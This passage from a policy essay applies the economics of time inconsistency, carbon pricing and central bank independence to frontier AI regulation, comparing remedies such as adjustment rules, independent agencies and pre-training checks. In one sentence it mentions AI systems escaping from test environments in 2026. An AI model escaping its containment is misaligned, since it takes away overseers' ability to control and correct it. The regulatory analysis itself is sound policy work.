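| Doubt about the risk | After serious incidents or persuasive test results | Firms whose own staff rated the danger low |
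| Unclear duties | When standards or official guidance appear | Firms with the vaguest duties |

Researchers can now test the last of these in Europe. The standard for companies' quality management took legal effect in October 2026, more than a year before the first postponed duties begin. Companies that were waiting for clarity can now start work on quality management, while those that expect another postponement will not. Comparing monthly compliance hiring before and after October would help show which group is larger.

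The same exercise is harder for frontier developers because a dozen companies are too few for fine statistical comparisons, and one event often changes several things at once. For example, the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 gave developers reason to think both that the danger was greater and that governments would be stricter, so a later increase in safety spending could be a response to either. Detailed, dated records from inside each company would be more useful than another survey.

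### What carbon prices reveal about belief

The price in Europe's carbon market comes closer to a continuous measure of whether companies believe a policy will be kept. A company must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and it can save unused allowances for later years. Companies that expect the EU to keep reducing the supply save allowances now, which raises the price long before allowances become scarce. They have little reason to save them if they expect the EU to relent.

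The EU carbon price was below €10 a tonne in 2017, €20–30 in 2019–20 and around €80 in 2022. Sitarz, Pahle and colleagues (2024), in *EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors*, compared these prices with results from two versions of a model of the European electricity system. In one version, companies look only ten years ahead and revise their plans every five, while in the other they foresee everything up to 2070. The short-sighted version fits the prices before 2018 better, and the farsighted version fits the later prices better.

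The EU tightened the system during those years, but in the model a tighter limit alone can't explain the first price rise if companies remained short-sighted. Sitarz and colleagues suggest that the reforms also persuaded companies that the EU was serious. They estimate that if companies became short-sighted again, the price could drop below €30 and annual investment in onshore wind could fall to a third of its peak. During the 2022 energy crisis, Poland proposed freezing the price at €30 or suspending the market. The EU refused, and in the model's terms companies kept acting as if they believed in the policy.

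This work never observes what companies believe. A company that ignores the 2040s because it distrusts politicians looks the same as one that never plans that far ahead. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where the team works, says a falling carbon price may mean either that cutting emissions has become cheaper or that companies no longer believe the emissions limit will hold. The World Economic Forum (2026) adds that speculation can distort carbon prices, although in the model, outside investors who buy 5% of the auctioned allowances raise the price by less than €10.

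AI safety rules have no such price, because developers don't buy anything whose value depends on how strict the rules will be in ten years. Prediction markets could offer bets on whether a law will still be in force on a given date, but those bets wouldn't reflect the chance that the regulator quietly stops checking compliance. The hiring plans of companies that audit AI developers might be a better guide, because those companies would lose money if the audit requirement lapsed.

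### Rushing to beat a rule

Developers might also respond to an announced rule by hurrying. Economists call the climate version of this the green paradox. Oil companies that expect restrictions later sell more oil now, which lowers the price and raises current emissions. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the Waxman-Markey bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2%. In *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2017) found a similar effect in coal and calculated that the debate over the American climate bill may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, about 0.2% of annual US emissions, before the effort collapsed in April 2010.

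Other research finds that anticipation mostly works in the opposite direction. *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) attributes a 6.5% fall in investment by listed oil and gas companies between 2015 and 2019 to climate policies. In a model by Nico Bauer and colleagues, summarised by the Green Fiscal Policy Network, investors began abandoning coal power plants ten years before a strict policy took effect, and this outweighed the extra sales of fuel. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out*, that result requires governments to announce the policy credibly. Sprinz and Tørstad add that producers often can't speed up production much, because their short-term capacity is limited.

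The oil argument depends on a fixed stock, since a barrel sold today can't be sold in 2040. Releasing a model today doesn't use up anything the developer could release later. But *Announcing Climate Policy* (Smulders, Tsur and Zemel, 2010) shows that an announced carbon tax can raise emissions before the tax takes effect even when fuel isn't scarce, because households change how much they save. In the paper's model, this happens even if households doubt that the government will carry out the policy.

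For AI, the most direct reason to release models early is a grace period for existing ones. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, developers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the EU's duties. Later models had to comply at once.

Suppose that compliance costs a developer 10 a year, that releasing a model before the deadline exempts it for two years, and that hurrying to do so loses the developer 8 because the work is unfinished. A developer certain of enforcement hurries, because the exemption saves it 20. One that sees only a one-in-four chance of enforcement does not, because its expected saving is only 5. A cluster of releases just before the deadline would therefore suggest that developers expected the rule to be enforced, whereas the time-inconsistency argument depends on their expecting it to be relaxed.

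OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the exemption. Either the duties were too light to be worth avoiding, or the company wasn't worried about enforcement, which could not begin for another year.

A developer might also hurry because it is betting on relaxation, hoping to have so many customers by the deadline that the government won't dare to withdraw the model. It would then push to win customers even where the law exempts nobody, but companies competing for the same customers would behave in much the same way.

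A rule that could block dangerous models might discourage developers from building them rather than lead them to hurry, as the prospect of carbon pricing discouraged investment in coal plants. If developers did want to hurry, computing power would limit how much training they could bring forward. They could more easily cut the weeks of testing between the end of training and release.

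## When binding future governments would help and when it would not

If developers hold back because they expect the government to relax a rule, the obvious remedy is to make relaxing it harder. A legislature could require a large majority to change the rule, or give control of it to an agency that ministers can't overrule. Whether this would help depends on why the government would otherwise relax the rule.

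In the release game, a government facing a harm of 30 gets a payoff of 30 if it can't commit itself and 50 if it can. Commitment gains it 20 by its own standards, so we can conclude that commitment helps it without settling whose view of AI is right.

Now suppose two parties alternate in office. One puts the harm at 30 and the other at 5. The first party binds the state to the rule and then loses an election. It still estimates that the rule leaves the country 20 better off. The new government estimates that the safeguards required for each model cost 10 and prevent only 5 of harm, but the people who voted for it cannot change the rule, which still reflects the losing party's estimate.

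A party that thinks AI safety rules are harmful could also bind its successors not to make any, much as the moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have restricted the states. Both sides are convinced they are right, so that conviction is a poor reason to entrench a rule.

There are better reasons to bind future governments. The harm might fall on people who have no vote, such as foreigners or later generations. A mistaken release might also be irreversible, whereas a government can always allow a delayed one later. But these are arguments about fairness and irreversible harm, and they have to persuade people who don't share the first party's estimate.

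Parties that agree about the danger, by contrast, may both gain if the state binds itself. This happens in Harstad and Kessler's model, where each party wants the policy but would rather leave the burden to its successor. Both should then vote to bind the state. A rough way to check that both gain is to require as large a majority to entrench a rule as to repeal it, because one party would usually need some of its opponents' votes.

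Other causes need other remedies. None of the economists who proposed the remedies in the table wrote about frontier AI, so the last column extends their work to it.

| Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | Possible form for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment rule | Time inconsistency combined with new information | Safeguards that depend on a model's measured capabilities |
| Stricter agency | Time inconsistency, and lobbying of politicians | An independent body that decides on releases |
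| Early subsidy | Time inconsistency, and some of the risk from elections | Public funding of safety research |
| Early check | Time inconsistency | Tests and security reviews before training |
| Tradeable permits | Time inconsistency, and weak support for the rule | Licences that lose their value if the rule lapses |
| Treaty | International rivalry | Matching rules in rival countries |

### Committing to an adjustment

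Jakob and Brunner (2014), in *Optimal Commitment Under Uncertainty*, consider a regulator that doesn't yet know how much damage climate change will do. They show that the regulator can achieve the best possible outcome by committing to an adjustment rule, which sets emissions cuts according to how bad the damage turns out to be, but not by committing to a fixed target for those cuts.

Kleit's model of technology-forcing standards can illustrate why. As before, early improvement costs F², late improvement costs 2H², and each unit is worth 4 to society on average. Now suppose nobody learns a unit's true value until the early work is over. The table shows society's average net gain.

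| True value of a unit | No commitment | Fixed standard of 3 | Adjustment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 or 6, equally likely | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0 four times in five, otherwise 20 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

In the second row, the adjustment rule requires 2.5 units if the value is low and 3.5 if it is high. The firm does 2 of those units early, because the standard depends on the danger and the firm can't lower the standard by being unprepared. A regulator without commitment also responds to the danger, but it requires only the late work that is still worthwhile, on top of anything the firm has already done, so the firm does nothing early.

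The last row most closely resembles catastrophic AI risk, since the danger is usually absent and occasionally severe. A fixed standard does worse there than no commitment, because it is too strict in the four harmless cases and far too lax in the fifth. A government that expects to learn a great deal shouldn't bind itself to a fixed standard, even if developers are counting on its leniency.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the form of an adjustment rule, because it paired capability levels with safeguard levels. The trigger in a law of this kind should be a fact about the danger, measured by someone other than the developer. AI tests of danger are often inconclusive, so the law also has to state which duty applies when they are.

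A government that would break a fixed rule might also break an adjustment rule. Jakob and Brunner's result shows which rule is worth promising, but the government still needs a way to keep that promise.

### A regulator stricter than the government

One way to bind future governments is to give the decision to somebody who wants to keep the promise. In *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, Helm, Hepburn and Mash propose an independent policymaker for the carbon tax, modelled on a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

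In the release game, the government lets the developer release an unsafe model when the harm is 30 and late safeguards cost 50. An agency that counted harm at 1.8 times its real value would see a harm of 54 and insist on the safeguards. The developer would foresee this and pay 10 for early safeguards, so the agency would never have to require late ones.

Any weight above about 1.67 has this effect. But if the agency also writes the rules, a weight above 2 would lead it to require safeguards costing 10 to prevent a harm of 5. In that case, the government has to choose an agency with a weight between about 1.67 and 2. Like the strict agency in Kleit's model, such an agency would also enforce the rule against a developer that had honestly tried and failed, which in this example leaves society 20 worse off.

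Elected politicians can still decide what the agency is for. In *Central Banking in a Democracy* (1996), Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, argues that an independent central bank is compatible with democracy if elected representatives set its goals, appoint its leaders and keep ultimate control in dire cases. Keynes took a similar view in 1932, according to Bibow's *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* (2001). He wanted the government to choose the main aims of monetary policy and leave the technique to experts, who would have to open their conduct to outside criticism.

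That division of labour is harder for AI. Forder (2022) argues in *The fallacies of central bank independence* that independence seemed democratic only because economists treated the central bank as having a single job with no difficult trade-offs. An AI agency would face a large trade-off every time it held back a useful model, and it would have no equivalent of a 2% inflation target. A legislature could require the agency to block any model whose probability of causing a given catastrophe exceeds a set threshold, but the agency would still have to estimate that probability from ambiguous tests.

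An agency can also have interests of its own. Forder recalls Milton Friedman's fear that an independent central bank would listen too much to banks, and the economists Chant and Acheson's argument that central banks pursue prestige and self-preservation. An AI agency would depend on a handful of developers for information and probably for staff. If it cared mostly about its own survival, it might avoid blocking a popular model. Delegation makes lobbying politicians less effective, but gives the industry a reason to lobby the agency.

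### Acting before training

A government can avoid time inconsistency by paying for safeguards while they are still cheap. *Climate Policy without Commitment* (2010) considers a government that announces future climate policies to encourage research, then has no incentive to carry them out once the technology exists. The time inconsistency disappears if the government can subsidise research by the right amount today, and that amount is no larger than it would be for a government that could commit. If the government pays less, the carbon tax should be higher than would otherwise be best.

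In the release game, the government would give the developer 10 for safeguards before training. The finished model would then be safe, and society would get 50 even if the government later repealed all its rules. If raising public money costs society an extra 20%, society gets 48, still far better than 30.

A government has more reason to break a promise of payment when the payment is due after the work is done. In *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino 2008), a government promises to pay a firm once the firm completes a project. When the project is finished, the government would rather keep the money, and it can claim that the project didn't really succeed. A large prize for solving a problem in AI alignment would have the same weakness. A grant paid as the work proceeds leaves the government little to renege on.

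Subsidies suit research better than they suit the recurring costs of safety. A single payment can't cover the sales that a developer loses each time it withholds a capability. Governments may also pay for work that developers would have done anyway, since Anthropic has added safeguards and delayed training without any subsidy. Funding universities and independent laboratories reduces this risk and helps officials learn what is technically possible without relying on the companies they regulate. A later government that dislikes AI rules could cut the budget, but the existing findings would remain, so research funding offers some protection against a change of government without binding future ones.

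The government could also check developers before they train a model, while safeguards are still cheap enough for it to insist on them. This restricts the early choice directly, as a law against building on the flood plain does. The government can't test the new model yet, but it can check the developer's security against theft and whether the safeguards on its previous model withstood attacks.

Even this check can come too late. Suppose a developer arrives at it without safeguards, and its data centres would stand idle while it builds them, at a loss of 25. Requiring the safeguards would then cost 35 in total, more than the harm they prevent, so the government would let training begin. Developers whose computers are expensive to leave idle would therefore have a reason to arrive unprepared. To avoid this, the check has to take place before the developer commits its computing power to the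 new model, or the developer must be able to use that power for something else in the meantime.

### Giving firms a stake in the rule

Gersbach and Glazer found that tradeable permits can prevent firms from forcing a regulator to abandon a rule. A firm that has invested in cutting its pollution needs fewer permits and can sell the rest, but the permits are worth money only while the government enforces the limit. The firms that invested therefore want enforcement. They also show that every firm may invest and the government may keep the rule even if nobody trades permits and their price is low, because the low price and lack of trading may just reflect how much pollution firms have cut.

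Tradable permits work for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. AI models aren't interchangeable in this way. A single unsafe model might cause a catastrophe, so a government trying to prevent that can't let a careful developer sell its unused right to release an unsafe model. Permits for computing power would be easier to trade, but they would reward developers for using less of it in training, and a small reduction doesn't make a model safe.

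The idea of a stake could still apply to AI. If the government bought AI services only from developers that had passed outside tests, those developers would defend the requirement, because they would lose part of their advantage without it. They might also defend tests that had become useless, or ask for harder ones to keep newcomers out. Brunner and colleagues list investors' stakes in emission markets, a long-term framework law and an independent agency as three ways to make carbon policy more credible, but they call all three "palliative".

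### Whether delegation only moves the problem

The best-known objection to an independent agency comes from McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), which argues that a government that can't keep its promise about inflation can't keep its promise to leave the central bank alone either. A contract between the government and the bank would only relocate the temptation to break the promise. Forder adds that the economists who developed the theory of time inconsistency had the Federal Reserve in mind as the policymaker, so they can hardly have thought that handing policy to a central bank would solve the problem. A government that wanted to release an unsafe AI model could likewise dismiss the head of the safety agency, rewrite its mandate or cut its budget.

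Defenders of delegation reply that these steps are difficult to take. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, quotes Alesina's argument that dismissing a central banker is institutionally harder than going back on an announcement. Persson and Tabellini, whom Rotondi also quotes, add that the steps have to be difficult only for as long as existing wage contracts last.

For AI, the equivalent period runs from the developer's decision about safeguards to the release of the model. A government could therefore solve much of the problem with a short commitment. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before new economic rules take effect, and a similar delay could apply to any loosening of a safety rule. A newly elected government could still repeal the rule, but the repeal would take effect too late to affect most models already in training. The law would need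 a rule for adjusting to urgent new evidence during the delay.

*Institutions for Monetary Stability* describes another way to build in a delay. Politicians appoint trustees for long terms, and the trustees choose the policymakers. The policymakers serve short terms, so the trustees can replace incompetent ones.

The cost of breaking a promise doesn't have to be large to make a government keep it. In the release game, the government gains 20 by excusing an unprepared developer when the harm is 30, so any cost above 20 deters it. But Perino assumes that a law is as costly to pass as to repeal. The government would then spend 20 on commitment to gain 20, which is barely worthwhile. Commitment is worth much more when the harm is 70 and late safeguards cost 90. By the deadline, the 40 spent on training is gone, so releasing the unsafe model is worth 30 and insisting on safeguards is worth only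 10. Excusing the developer again gains 20. But with the training cost included, society ends up at −10 without commitment and 50 with it, so it is worth spending 20 on commitment to gain 60.

Jensen (1997), in an earlier paper with the same title as Rotondi's, is more pessimistic. In Jensen's model, the government can change the central banker's terms after the public has formed its expectations, at a cost that rises with the size of the change. As Rotondi sets it out, inflation is then

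B / (1 + φΛ²)

where B is inflation without delegation, φ is how heavily the cost of changing the terms weighs on the government, and Λ is a number above 1 that rises with the temptation to create surprise inflation. If B is 10% and Λ is 2, inflation falls to 5% when φ is 0.25 and to 2% when φ is 1. It never reaches zero, because a very small change costs almost nothing and the government always makes one.

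Releasing a model is usually a bigger step than that, so a moderate deterrent may be enough to prevent it. Jensen's result applies better to less visible leniency. The politicians who oversee an agency might press it to accept a slightly weaker test each time, and no single concession would be worth a public fight.

Jensen also finds that these costs can weaken a government's concern for its reputation. With the same numbers and no delegation, a government keeps its promise if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one, but with delegation and φ at 1, that threshold rises to 83%. Delegation keeps inflation fairly low even after the public stops trusting the government, so the government has less to fear from losing that trust. Rotondi replies that central bankers can build reputations of their own, in which case the cost of overruling them must be fairly high but not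 prohibitive.

Perino's model helps to settle the dispute because it treats delegating a decision as being as hard to reverse as writing the policy into law. If the best policy never changes, McCallum is right and delegation adds nothing. But if the best policy may change for reasons that a law can't spell out, an official who responds to news can adjust it without exploiting the firm. That makes commitment more attractive, so the government invests more in it. The strongest case for an AI agency may therefore be that it can judge dangers that nobody can define in a statute. Perino assumes, however, that the official doesn't share the government's temptation to exploit the firm.

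Legal independence also needs political support. Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, writes that Paul Volcker had more independence than his immediate predecessors because Presidents Carter and Reagan supported him. Forder takes this as evidence that the law itself does little to determine how independent a central bank is. Who can revoke a delegation matters too. An essay from the Cato Institute argues that the elected executive is the last body that should hold monetary power, and that the legislature should write the central bank's mandate and be able to withdraw it. A similar arrangement for AI would stop one department from imposing and lifting restrictions by itself, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026.

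McCallum's objection also applies to delegating the decision to an international body. *Delegating climate policy to a supranational authority* (2018) finds that countries have a recurrent incentive to change such an authority's mandate. An international AI agency could help with rivalry between states, but its members would be tempted to rewrite its rules whenever their own developers were unprepared for them.

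### Whether a government can decline the temptation

McCallum also objects that a central bank may not need binding. If it understands that trying to create surprise inflation is futile, it can stop trying. Bibow thinks this assumes the problem away, but also considers the problem unreal because no sensible policymaker would keep aiming for unemployment below its normal level.

Blinder (2006) doubts the theory for a similar reason. *Monetary Policy Today* starts from the usual objective, in which the central bank aims for normal unemployment, and a bank with that aim gains nothing from surprise inflation. Blinder regards the debate over time inconsistency as finished, "although others may disagree", but cites Cukierman's point that the bias towards inflation returns if the bank dislikes high unemployment and doesn't mind low unemployment.

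These objections are weaker for AI. Surprise inflation creates no extra jobs once everyone expects it, so a central bank may well conclude that it is pointless. But a government that excuses an unprepared developer gets a valuable model sooner, even if everyone expected the decision. In the release game, refusing lowers the government's payoff by 20, and it recovers that loss only if the refusal leads developers to prepare for later models.

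Blinder's argument suggests looking closely at what officials want. An official whose only duty was to prevent catastrophes would not be tempted to approve an unsafe model, but would also have no reason to approve a useful one that carried a slight risk. More independence isn't always better either. Debelle and Fischer make this point about central banks, noting that Germany's Bundesbank achieved stable prices but sacrificed a lot of output to do so.

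McCallum nevertheless supports independent central banks, for a different reason. McCallum (2010) explains in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* that looser monetary policy raises output and employment within two or three months but inflation only after a year or two. Impatient politicians will therefore choose too much inflation even if nobody has acted on a forecast of what they will do. A new AI model likewise brings revenue and users at once, while the damage from misuse may take longer to appear. An agency that gives more weight to the long term than the government does could make better decisions about releases, even if no developer had counted on leniency.
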